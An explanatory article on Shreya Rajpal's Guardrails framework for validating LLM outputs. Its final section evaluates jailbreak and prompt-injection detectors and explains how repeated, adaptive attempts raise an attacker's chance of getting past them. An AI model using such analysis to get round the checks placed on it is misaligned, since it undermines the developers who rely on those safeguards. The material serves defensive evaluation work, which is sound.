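# Shreya Rajpal on guardrails and output validation for reliable LLM applications

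## Rajpal's career and her case for checking every output

Shreya Rajpal is a machine-learning engineer who created Guardrails, an open-source Python framework for checking the output of large language models, and runs the company Guardrails AI. She holds that neither prompting nor training guarantees that a particular output is correct, so software should check each output before using it.

Rajpal studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi from 2012 to 2016 and took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2018, according to *Shreya Rajpal*, her profile on The Org, a directory of companies and their staff. She then spent a year at Drive.ai, a self-driving start-up, building perception models that interpret readings from LiDAR, a laser range sensor. From June 2019 to July 2021 she worked at Apple, at first in its secretive Special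 Projects Group. In August 2021 she became a founding engineer at Predibase, a machine-learning infrastructure company, where she led the infrastructure team, according to TWIML AI's short biography, *Shreya Rajpal*.

Rajpal started Guardrails while she was still at Predibase. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 29 January 2023. She released the package in March and left Predibase the same month. In a description preserved in a copy from 15 March, *ShreyaR/guardrails* (2023), she told users to expect "sharp edges and bugs". She was working on Guardrails full time by 15 May, the date of Latent Space's podcast interview *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*. GeekWire names Diego Oppenheimer, who had earlier co-founded the machine-learning company Algorithmia, as her co-founder. The company has since added Snowglobe, a product for testing AI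 agents, so Rajpal sells the kind of tool she recommends.

That argument relies on a few terms. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. A hallucination is an output that states something false or, where the developer supplied sources, something they do not support. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. The model can still make claims the documents do not support, a weakness Rajpal discussed in TWIML AI's *Ensuring LLM Safety for Production Applications with Shreya Rajpal* (2023). A jailbreak is an input written to make a model break its rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in a model's input, for instance in a web page it processes, that redirects the model from its task.

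### From a database query to a model call

Rajpal encountered the problem at the end of 2022, while building small applications of her own. She told Latent Space that they often worked and often failed, and that she could control them only through the prompt. Developers in that position resorted to capital letters and exclamation marks. In another 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails*, she described a prototype that extracted the fees and interest rates from her own credit-card agreement. Another program was to store the results, so an interest rate had to be a number within a plausible range. She could state these requirements exactly but had no way to enforce them.

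In her conference talk *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023) explained the difficulty by comparing a database with a language model. Each time a database is queried for how much a certain user spent last month, it returns the figure that matches its stored records. Programmers can build large systems on such answers because each part can rely on the one below it. A language model asked the same question several times may give different answers.

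The problem grows when one program uses the output of another. If each model call in a chain is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, ten calls in a row are all right with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. (These figures are illustrative; Rajpal spoke of "compounding errors" without giving numbers.) A person can stop an error from spreading, as when a programmer ignores a bad suggestion from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or a ChatGPT user explains the mistake and asks again. When an application passes the output directly to other software, no person is there to catch the error.

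In Rajpal's account, even a better prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. RAG has the same limit, since placing a document in the prompt does not ensure that the answer comes from it. Training a model for the task requires a dataset, many experimental runs and the work of serving the model afterwards, which she knew well from Predibase, and it still does not guarantee any single answer.

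Most developers in 2023 rented a model from a provider instead, and the provider could replace it without notice. This happened to Rajpal with Guardrails, which turns a developer's requirements into prompts. She had tuned those prompts until they worked, but then the provider updated the model, the prompts stopped working, and she had to start again.

Most of Rajpal's case rests on its last step, which concerns rare inputs. Developers build applications that nobody foresaw, and users phrase requests in ways the developers did not foresee. Neither training data nor tests can cover this "long tail", she told Latent Space, and more data will not close the gap. A test before release can only sample the inputs, while a check at the moment of use has the much smaller job of judging one output, whatever input produced it. Rajpal's rule is therefore to release an output only after it passes its checks,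 and to send a failure back to the model or handle it another way.

The rule assumes that judging an output is easier, or at least more reliable, than producing one. This is clearly true for some tasks. For example, a database query that names a nonexistent table will fail as soon as software runs it on a test copy of the database. At the other extreme, Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution that she could not imagine writing a check for whether a text is funny. Her argument shows that outputs need checking in both cases but provides a way to check them only in the first.

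### The self-driving analogy

The remedy comes from her earlier work. Drive.ai divided the driving task between learned components and more predictable software, she told Latent Space, and engineers put guarantees at the boundaries between them. Typically, a perception model feeds a rule-based system that makes driving decisions. The perception model will sometimes be wrong, so the interface has to keep working when it is. In Guardrails, the LLM takes the place of the perception model, and the developer's ordinary code takes the place of the decision system.

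This is modest evidence. It shows that experienced engineers chose such a design in 2018 and 2019, but Rajpal gave no figures for how many errors the boundaries caught. The comparison also fits some outputs better than others. A car can carry both cameras and LiDAR, and she suggested to The Cognitive Revolution that a second sensor could verify the first. Similarly, a database provides independent evidence for checking a generated query, but an advertising slogan has no comparable source.

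The analogy with self-driving cars fits agents even less well. Agents are systems in which a model sets its own intermediate goals and acts on them. A car's engineers know in advance what a perception model should deliver, but when a model sets its goals as it goes along, something must also generate the criteria for success. Rajpal conceded in 2023 that this is difficult to reconcile with a developer knowing beforehand what a correct output looks like, and she called it a hard problem. In Neural Compass' *How Do We Put Guardrails on AI?* (2025), she was still drawing lessons for LLMs from self-driving cars, by then with an emphasis on testing in simulation.

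### Repeatable answers and correct answers

Rajpal often states her case in terms of determinism. She called machine learning "fundamentally non-deterministic" in *Trust, but Verify*, and she told Latent Space that guarantees are impossible even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of each token, the unit of text it produces. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs. But Rajpal reported that her team ran one experiment five times at temperature zero, with LLMs as evaluators and the same parameters, and got different benchmark numbers. She did not name the model or say how far the numbers differed.

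*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, provided better measurements. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

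The cause was the traffic on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order matters. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The computation repeats exactly if the whole batch repeats, but the result seems random to a user, who cannot see the other requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise distinguishes randomness in sampling, which fixing the random seed addresses, from variation caused by the numerical routines and the serving system, which needs a different fix.

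Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The change slowed a test workload on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. According to *LLM-42* (2026), published in January, such methods suited real services poorly, and operators largely kept them for debugging and verification. By November, in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had cut the delay per token to 1.04–1.17 times that of standard serving software, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for that software's built-in deterministic modes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repeatability as a "tractable engineering problem", not a fundamental limit.

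Rajpal observed a real effect but was wrong about its nature. Her practical complaint is still partly valid, because a customer of a hosted model does not control the server, and the guarantee in *Detent* holds only for one model on one fixed deployment. An unannounced update would void that guarantee.

Her case would lose rather little if every provider offered perfect repeatability, because repeatability and correctness are different properties. A system is reproducible if the same input always gives the same output, and correct if each output meets the requirements for its input. Outputs can vary without being wrong. The Feynman answers first diverged over two true statements, since Queens is part of New York City. A system can also repeat the same error every time. Xin and colleagues gave two open models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test under light, heavy and extreme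 server load. With standard settings, the final answer changed with the load on 33 problems for one model and 16 for the other. In an existing deterministic mode, nothing changed with the load, and the models scored 93.63% and 94.69%, about the same as before. They were marked wrong on 84 and 70 problems respectively, the same ones at every load. Faults in the test explained some of these, but the models still missed some 3 to 4% of the problems on a corrected version.

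The database in Rajpal's own example illustrates the same point. It is dependable because a query has a defined meaning and the records determine the answer. A badly written query returns the same wrong figure every time. Repeatability helps a developer replay a failure and confirm that a repair worked, but it doesn't show whether the system will handle the next input correctly, even if that input differs from a tested one by a single word.

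This distinction also applies to Rajpal's use of "deterministic" for her own checks. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that many of the checks were themselves models with some randomness. She agreed and explained that she meant a mixture of fixed rules, small models whose random seed the developer controls, and further LLM calls that are "not deterministic at all". A fixed seed makes a small model's verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct, and there are still many rare inputs that are unfamiliar to it.

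### What better models would change

Rajpal expected the lack of determinism and the long tail to remain even as models improved. In May 2023, Latent Space raised the objection that better models would make the problem disappear, and asked which of their limits she was betting on. She expected models to take in more text at once, respond faster and use memory more efficiently, and she expected prices to fall. She also thought providers would build in their own checks, and had already noticed that web addresses in model outputs were valid more often than before.

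Engineers have since shown how to remove the first. The second is harder to assess because her claim concerns guarantees, while progress comes as lower failure rates. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand reduces the bad outputs in a million calls from 10,000 to 100. Any error rate above zero is consistent with the claim that some inputs will still fail, but a low enough rate can make the claim unimportant. In an application whose errors do little harm, a check may eventually stop being worth running. Rajpal's rule of checking every output is most persuasive where a single failure can do serious harm.

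Labenz asked what checks would add. His company, Waymark, generates video scripts, and he found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, already returned the required format without special training and very rarely went badly wrong. Rajpal answered that checks could let a developer use a cheaper model with the same reliability. She saw more value, though, in applications where the model is a component of software, such as an automated receptionist that must follow a set procedure and must not ask callers for private information. Labenz thought that better models would lead developers to attempt harder things, so reliability would remain a problem for the foreseeable future.

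Her other reply was that correctness differs between applications, so no provider can build it in for everyone. Most businesses want profanity removed, but she had spoken with developers of chatbots that imitate particular people, and a profanity filter would spoil their products. A separate check also lets a developer change the definition of a correct output without retraining a model. This argument is a good reason to let each developer write the requirements, but a weaker reason to enforce them outside the model, since a model that always followed instructions could take the same requirements from its prompt.

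## How Guardrails specifies an output and enforces its structure

Guardrails applies Rajpal's rule by wrapping each model call in a guard. The developer gives the guard a description of the desired output, a set of validators, and a failure policy for each validator. A validator is code, sometimes containing a model, that checks an input or output against one requirement and returns pass or fail. The failure policy determines what happens when validation fails.

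### One call through a guard

Suppose a letting agency wants to extract the district and monthly rent from advertisements for flats and store them in a database. It needs structured output, meaning output that follows a declared format. Here the format is JSON, which stores data as named fields. The first version of Guardrails took such requests in RAIL, the Reliable AI Markup Language. RAIL is a dialect of XML, a format built from nested tags, and the agency's specification might look like this:

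```xml
<rail version="0.1">
  <output>
    <object name="flat">
      <string name="district" description="Part of the city"
              format="one-line" on-fail-one-line="noop"/>
      <integer name="rent" description="Monthly rent in euros"
               format="min-val: 1" on-fail-min-val="reask"/>
    </object>
  </output>
  <prompt>
    Extract the details of the flat from this advertisement.
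    ${advert}
    ${gr.xml_prefix_prompt}
    ${output_schema}
    ${gr.json_suffix_prompt}
  </prompt>
</rail>
```

Each tag gives the type of a field, and `name` becomes its key in the JSON. The `description` acts as a short prompt for that field alone. `format` attaches a validator, and `on-fail` sets what happens when validation fails. Here, Guardrails sends a rent below 1 back to the model but only logs a district that spans several lines.

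According to Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*, the guard first compiles the specification into a prompt. It inserts the advertisement, removes the `on-fail` attributes and replaces `${output_schema}` with the remaining description of the fields. The two `gr` lines expand into stock instructions, such as "return only valid JSON" and "enter `null` where unsure".

The model might then return `{"flat": {"district": "Altona", "rent": 0}}`. The district passes but the rent fails, so the guard sends a re-ask, a new prompt containing the failed output and why it failed. Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution that the guard combines only the wrong parts into one request and merges the new values into the old output. The developer sets the maximum number of re-asks.

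Re-asking is one of several policies. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* applies them to a single output, "damn you!", which a toy validator rejects as toxic:

| Failure policy | What the guard does | Result for "damn you!" |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | Sends the output and the reason for its failure back to the model | A new attempt |
| Fix | Applies a repair written into the validator | "you!" |
| Filter | Drops the failing field and keeps the rest of a structured output | Empty response |
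| Refrain | Withholds the whole output | Empty response |
| Exception | Raises an error for the surrounding program to handle | Error |
| Fix, then re-ask | Repairs and tests again, and re-asks only if the repair fails | "you!", if it passes |
| Record only ("noop") | Logs the failure and returns the output unchanged | "damn you!" |

Rajpal also listed falling back on another system in *Trust, but Verify*.

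"Record only" lets the bad output through, contrary to Rajpal's rule that an application should use an output only after it passes. It was the default in 2023 and still is. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a validator for personal data flags a sentence containing a name and an email address, but the sentence comes out unchanged. The default is reasonable for a developer who wants to learn how often a check fails before letting it block anything. But if someone adds a validator without setting a policy, it only logs failures and doesn't block the output.

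If a RAIL specification contains a type or a check that Guardrails does not support, the guard treats the field as plain text and skips its quality checks, unless the developer has turned on a strict setting.

Fixes need care because they can change an output's meaning. If a field is limited to two words, the repair keeps the first two, so "late payment fee" becomes "late payment", which passes validation but no longer names a fee.

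### From XML to Python classes

Rajpal told Latent Space that "why XML?" was the question she heard most. She had started with Python classes but found them too verbose for just showing what the output should look like. She then tried several declarative formats. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, she found that she had to put any extra information in a field's name. XML separates the properties of a field from the fields nested inside it. For example, a list of fees can have a description and a minimum length as attributes, with each fee as a child of the list.

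The same argument applies to JSON and YAML, two common formats for data and settings, though she did not discuss them individually. Neither has attributes, so a description must be another nested entry. A later test by her company suggests that this can confuse a model. JSON Schema, a standard for describing JSON in JSON, lists an object's fields under an entry named "properties". Guardrails AI's *Construction Derby* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo frequently copied that entry into its answers and put the data inside it.

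Her other main reason was error handling. In HTML, a button can carry a handler that runs when someone clicks it. RAIL attaches a failure policy to a field in the same way, so one field can trigger a re-ask while another only logs its failure. The hosts also brought up SQL-like syntax and LMQL, a query language for LLMs. Rajpal thought learning a new dialect of SQL would burden developers more than writing markup. She also wanted non-programmers to be able to use RAIL, and friends who were not engineers had learned it.

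Rajpal said some developers "really hate xml", though others told her that large companies were comfortable with it. By May 2023 she was working with outside contributors on a version that started from code. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared fields and types, had already influenced RAIL's validation, and by her talk that October guards also accepted Pydantic classes. Rajpal had at first rejected Python classes, but Guardrails AI's *Generate structured data*, part of the current documentation, starts from a Pydantic class and doesn't use RAIL.

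### Checking a database query by running it

One of Rajpal's favourite examples was text-to-SQL, turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. When the application starts, Guardrails builds a sandbox, an isolated test database, from the real database's connection details or a file describing its tables. Building it only once saves time on later questions. For each question, the guard adds the table layout and similar past examples to the prompt, then runs the model's query in the sandbox.

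Take the question "How much did customer 17 spend in May?" The model might write:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM payment WHERE customer_id = 17 AND month = 5
```

If the table's real name is `payments`, the sandbox returns an error such as "no such table: payment". Under a re-ask policy, the guard sends the query and the error back to the model. Rajpal told Latent Space that local software could instead compare the unknown name with the existing table names and substitute the closest match, which would be cheaper because it avoids a second model call. Other validators can reject queries that read private tables or columns, or that contain commands such as DROP, which deletes a table.

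In her talk, Rajpal said that the sandbox and re-asks together "really substantially improved" query correctness, but she gave no figure. An improvement is plausible because the error message gives the model a fact about the database that it had missed.

A query that runs may still return the wrong result. The query above does not specify a year, so once the table name is right, it will add up the customer's spending in every May on record, and the sandbox will report no error. Matching table names locally can also introduce such a mistake. If a query names `sales` and the database contains `sales_eu` and `sales_us`, substituting either one produces a query that runs but leaves one region out of the total.

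### How much re-asking helps

Re-asking can fix most failures with few extra calls. If 90% of attempts pass and attempts are independent, one re-ask raises the pass rate to 99% and two raise it to 99.9%. In general, the share still failing after *r* re-asks is 0.1<sup>*r*+1</sup>. With a limit of two re-asks, every request needs a first call, 10% need a second and 1% need a third, so the average is 1.11 calls per request.

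Real failures are correlated, because the same model receives nearly the same prompt and tends to make the same mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, repeated its "properties" error across documents when the prompt contained only the schema, and its scores recovered once the prompt included an example.

Suppose the model always fails on one input in twenty, its other failures are independent, and 90% of first attempts still pass. Two re-asks raise the pass rate to just under 95%, with an average of 1.15 calls per input. More re-asks cannot raise it above 95%.

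A re-ask that includes the reason for the failure can be more useful than repeating the same request. For example, a model given the correct name of a table is much more likely to succeed on its second attempt. But re-asking can't recover information missing from the source, such as the rent in an advertisement that doesn't state it.

An output can also pass validation without giving the user what they asked for. In *Use on_fail actions*, Guardrails AI asks a model to make up a person and an email address while a validator forbids personal data. After one re-ask, the output passes, but it has placeholders instead of a name and email address.

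### Enforcing structure during generation

Guardrails checks an output after the model has finished it, whereas constrained decoding prevents the model from producing a malformed one. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding software tracks the output so far, works out which tokens the format allows next, and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, if the format is an object with one number named `value`, the output has to begin with an opening brace, and another opening brace can't follow `{"val`.

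Constrained decoding needs access to the model at every token. Joseph Catrambone (2024) explained in *Generating Guaranteed JSON from open source models with constrained decoding* that Guardrails AI offered it only for models running locally because a hosted model would require a round trip to the provider for each token. A provider avoids the delay from these round trips because it runs the model itself.

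Providers introduced these controls in stages. OpenAI released function calling in June 2023. The developer describes the functions a program offers, and the model returns the name of one with values for its parameters, but at first nothing forced those values to match the description. JSON mode, released in November 2023, aims to produce valid JSON but does not guarantee the requested fields. In *OpenAI*, a note on the later launch of Structured Outputs, the programmer Simon Willison recalled that both features usually worked but that neither was certain to return even valid JSON.

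Guardrails AI tested both features in *Construction Derby* on thirty documents. Nearly all the outputs were valid JSON, even when the developers had only asked for it in the prompt. But when a Pydantic class checked the fields, types and allowed values, function calling did worse than plain prompting in most cases. Typical faults were a label outside the permitted list and a `null` in place of a number. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers still needed to check the outputs of function calling.

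The article came out on 7 August 2024, a day after OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced constrained decoding for hosted models, including a strict setting for function calling. OpenAI had trained a new version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, and on the company's own benchmark it matched them 93% of the time, or 100% with constrained decoding. This supports Rajpal's view that training alone does not guarantee an output, since OpenAI closed the remaining gap with deterministic software. However, that software runs during generation, so there is little need to check the format afterward.

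Anthropic released its own version on 14 November 2025 and made it generally available the following February, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). In its current guide, *Structured outputs*, Anthropic promises valid JSON with the right types and all required fields, and no need for retries due to schema violations.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* now covers numerical ranges, text patterns, dates, email addresses and the length of lists. Rajpal's credit-card prototype requires an interest rate to be a number within a plausible range, which a developer could now enforce without a validator. The guarantee may fail mainly when the model refuses a request on safety grounds or when an output reaches its length limit before it is complete.

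### What constrained decoding leaves unchecked

A well-formed value can still be wrong. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated, and may invent values as a result. Catrambone gives a subtler example, a receipt with a stated total of $300 that he converted into JSON with every field of the right type. The entry for a pair of magic boots gave a quantity of two and a price of $100. If that price is for each pair, the items add up to $400. The receipt doesn't show whether it is. A schema sets limits on each field but cannot require the items to add up to the total, which a validator can check in a few lines of Python.

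Constrained decoding can also hide a badly chosen requirement. The example in *Generate structured data* uses a pattern that accepts only customer names of exactly two capitalised words, but two of its three customers are "nelson and murdock" and "polk and wardell", whose full names cannot pass. A validator would log a failure for each, and the developer could then correct the pattern. If the provider enforced the same pattern during generation, the model could not write either name correctly. It might produce "Nelson Murdock" instead, and no check would fail.

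Rajpal did not discuss function calling, JSON mode or constrained decoding in her 2023 interviews with Latent Space and The Cognitive Revolution or in *Trust, but Verify*. She came closest when she predicted that providers would build in some checks of their own. Documentation from her company, Guardrails AI, presents these methods and Guardrails' validation as complementary. In its examples, one Pydantic class supplies both the schema sent to the provider and the validators run on the answer. The same guard can use function calling, JSON mode, a strict schema, or constrained decoding on a local model.

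The alpha release of Guardrails AI's package offered guarantees of structure and type, validation of content, and corrective action after a failure. Model providers now largely offer the structure and type guarantees themselves, at least for developers who use their recent models. Rajpal told Latent Space that structure was among the package's most popular features, and in 2023 she recommended Guardrails even to developers who wanted nothing else, so this was a substantial loss. The package is still useful when a requirement depends on several fields together, on an outside system such as the SQL sandbox, or on what the text means. It also lets developers choose what happens when a check fails.

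## What checks on content can guarantee, from hallucination to jailbreaks

When a requirement depends on what a text means, a validator usually has to estimate whether the text meets it. Hallucination is the main example. In her September 2023 interview with TWIML AI, Rajpal discussed different types, including closed-domain hallucination, in which a model departs from the sources in its prompt. According to Microsoft Research's *VeriTrail* (2025), language models often do this even when told to keep to the source material.

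Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, the company's benchmark of its own and rival checks, divides most of these errors into intrinsic errors, which contradict the sources, and extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in them. Suppose a help-centre article reads "To change your password, open Account and choose Security." A chatbot that sends the customer to "Settings, then Privacy" makes an intrinsic error. If it adds that the new password needs twelve characters, which the article doesn't mention, it makes an extrinsic error.

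RAG allows both because the retrieved article only partly shapes the answer. The model has also learned from many other companies' help pages, where the password option is often under Settings. If the search returns the wrong article, or the article omits a step, the model can fill in what is usual elsewhere. Rajpal (2024) summed up RAG as "prompting on steroids" in *Building the Next Generation of Reliable AI*.

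### Three ways to check an answer against its sources

Rajpal's remedy is a provenance check, which tries to trace every statement in an answer to a passage in the sources. In Rajpal's example from *Trust, but Verify*, a customer asks a help-centre chatbot how to change a password, and the model invents the location of the setting. The answer fails the check, so the guard re-asks the model, pointing out the invented part and supplying the context again. The corrected answer passes and goes to the customer.

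She called this a toy example. Whether it works in practice depends on how the check recognises the invented setting, and she named three methods.

The cheapest method is embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* (2024) describes a validator that splits the sources and the answer into chunks, embeds both with the same model, and computes the cosine distance between each chunk of the answer and the nearest source chunks:

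d = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. A chunk passes if its distance is below a threshold. This check can miss errors because two sentences can be about the same thing and still disagree. "Open Settings and choose Privacy to change your password" is very close to the article's sentence, so it would probably pass. The default threshold of 0.8 is also lenient, since it accepts a cosine similarity of little more than 0.2. The company's own example sets the threshold to 0.2.

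Natural language inference (NLI) models can detect disagreement between texts. They classify whether a trusted text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither, which is labeled neutral. In her course lesson *Checking for hallucinations with natural language inference*, Rajpal gives a model the premise that the sun rises in the east and sets in the west. The model labels "the sun rises in the east" as entailed, with a score of 0.869, and "the sun rises in the west" as a contradiction, with 0.864. Her validator splits an answer into sentences, uses embeddings to find the five closest source sentences for each, and passes them to the classifier. The whole answer fails if any sentence is labeled neutral or a contradiction.

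This should catch the wrong menu, but it can also reject good answers. "Happy to help!" doesn't follow from any help-centre article, so the strict rule would reject it. The packaged validator in Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* (2024) uses only the nearest chunk by default. It may therefore reject a correct sentence that combines facts from two articles, because neither article supports all of it.

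The third method uses an LLM as the judge. Guardrails AI's *Provenance LLM* (2024) gives a model the three nearest chunks and asks whether they support the text, yes or no. An LLM can follow a paraphrase or combine passages better than a small classifier, but it adds another model call and can make the same kinds of mistake as the model it judges. Rajpal described such self-evaluation as "stacking two things that we can't trust on top of each other".

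On the company's benchmark, though, the LLM judge came first. Guardrails AI gives it a score of 0.77, against 0.75 for MiniCheck, a specialised model from Bespoke Labs that took about a sixth of the time. Microsoft's check scored 0.65, Vectara's 0.63 and Google's 0.50. The benchmark's usual measure is F1, which combines recall, the share of bad items that a check catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are right:

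F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A check would score 0.77 if it caught 77% of hallucinations and 77% of its flags were correct. The best check in the company's comparison therefore falls far short of a guarantee.

None of these methods tests whether a statement is true. If the company moved the password option last week and nobody updated the article, an answer that repeats the old location will pass and the correct one will fail. The documentation for all three validators includes an example whose sources are three sentences about the sun. The validator rejects "Pluto is the farthest planet from the sun", which a comment in the code describes as not false, only unsupported. The sentence is false by the current definition, since astronomers stopped classing Pluto as a planet in 2006. The validator would reject it whether or not it was true, because the sources do not mention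 Pluto.

### Rajpal's ranking of checkers

Rajpal said in 2023 that no single technique suits every guardrail, but she had an order of preference. The most reliable option is to ground the check in an external system, for example by running a database query in a sandbox. Fixed rules come next, such as requiring an interest rate taken from a document to end in a percentage sign. She put traditional machine learning and small, precise classifiers third, and thought they were enough to detect toxic language or harmful advice. She mentioned LLM self-reflection last.

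The order makes sense because passing a check tells you less at each step down. Running a query in a sandbox shows that it executes. Checking for a percentage sign gives a definite answer, but a wrong interest rate can have one too. A classifier's pass is only an estimate, and an LLM judge's estimate is also slower to get and harder to reproduce.

Developers can sometimes move a requirement up this order by narrowing it. The help centre could keep a list of every menu path in its application and reject any answer that names a path not on the list. That rule would always catch an invented setting but would miss a real path that leads to the wrong setting.

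Rajpal said in 2024 that rules often cannot detect problems such as bias, toxicity and hallucination, and that the guardrails for these are machine-learning models with adjustable thresholds. She said checks based on LLMs were by far the slowest and that her company used them only as a fallback. Independent tests give some support to her preference for small models. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of defences against hostile prompts, classifiers built on the older and much smaller models BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 outperformed more expensive defences. Guardrails based on LLMs generally detected more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

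### What "guarantee" means

Rajpal describes Guardrails in stronger terms than these methods might suggest. She told Latent Space that it was a contract with the user, and the hosts asked about her comparison with service-level agreements (SLAs), in which a provider promises a measurable level of service, such as 99.999% availability. It is unclear how anyone could write an SLA for a request to draft a marketing article.

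Rajpal said her guarantees covered only content, because Guardrails cannot control how long an external model takes to respond. A guard can enforce anything a developer can express in code or get a model to judge. For example, a developer can split an article into a title, a short summary and a detailed account, and limit the length or reading time of each.

"Enforce" here means that if the developer chooses a policy that blocks failures, the guard releases only outputs that pass its checks. This doesn't ensure that the user gets an answer, since every attempt might fail, and it doesn't set a maximum error rate the way an SLA for availability does. The guarantee is complete for a 100-word limit, because passing the check is the same as meeting the requirement. But a hallucination check relies on a fallible model to judge whether an output has enough support, so its guarantee is only as good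 as that model.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 contain something its sources do not support. A validator catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers. (The figures are illustrative, and the validator is better than any in the company's hallucination benchmark.)

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsupported answers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Good answers | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
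| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The check is clearly useful, since it cuts the share of unsupported answers from 5% to about 0.55% (50 of the 9,075 released). But more than half of the answers it blocked were good, and those 50 unsupported answers passed the check and reached users. A stricter threshold would let fewer unsupported answers through but would block more good ones than the current 475.

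As models improve, a validator with the same error rates blocks more good answers for each bad one it catches. If only 50 of the 10,000 answers were unsupported, the validator would catch 45 of them and block about 498 good ones, or about eleven good answers for every bad one.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The company makes its boldest claims about jailbreaks. Announcing a new detector in December, Rajpal (2024), in *New State-of-the-Art Guardrails*, wrote that it outperformed the top open-source and proprietary competitors. She gave these results:

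| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guardrails AI | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 0.755 | 0.733 |
| zhx123 | 0.719 | 0.750 |
| jackhhao | 0.620 | 0.707 |
| Meta Llama Prompt Guard | 0.500 | 0.666 |

Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025), published two months later, compares more than 20 guardrails in six categories, and the winner in every category came from the company's own catalogue. For jailbreaks, Guardrails AI reports F1 scores of 0.8118 for its detector and 0.8101 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small general-purpose model that Anthropic released in March 2024. That gap of 0.0017 is too small to support a claim of superior detection. The Guardrails detector also ran about 35 times faster, which is a good argument for small classifiers and a stronger one than the ranking.

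Meta's detector had an accuracy of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.666, which is possible only if it flagged almost all the harmless prompts. On a test in which half the prompts are attacks, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so accuracy is 0.5 and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. The winning score of 0.815 is therefore better compared with 0.667 than with zero. If half the prompts were attacks, the Guardrails detector missed about 18% of the attacks and flagged about 19% of the harmless prompts.

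False-alarm rates depend heavily on the test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that Prompt Guard flagged only 0.6% of the paper's harmless prompts, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. The tests may have used different versions or thresholds of Prompt Guard, and the company may have chosen harmless prompts that look like attacks. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a false-alarm rate from a published benchmark will hold in a different application.

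Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a detector from the security company Protect AI was 97% accurate but caught only 55% of attacks, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety was 98% accurate but caught 59%. Most prompts in the test were harmless, so a detector could score high on accuracy by letting them through.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models from six developers on 1,445 prompts. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right 85.3% of the time. All ten models did substantially worse on newly written attacks than on prompts from public benchmarks. A likely reason is that developers had trained their models on the public prompts or similar ones.

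The evidence on prompt injection is no stronger. *SoK* (2025), a systematic study of jailbreak guardrails, tested LLM-based guardrails on 203 injection attempts. None made a guardrail abandon its task, but the study rates the guardrails' ability to filter such inputs as "modest at best".

Even a high average detection rate would protect less against jailbreaks than against hallucination, because an attacker can keep trying. A customer asking about a password is not trying to get a wrong answer, so the average describes that customer's risk fairly well. If a detector stops 90% of an attacker's attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. At 99% detection, 300 attempts give a 95% chance. Attackers can also learn from each failure and reuse whatever succeeds, so the average over a fixed list of prompts sets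 no upper limit on their success. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the detector.

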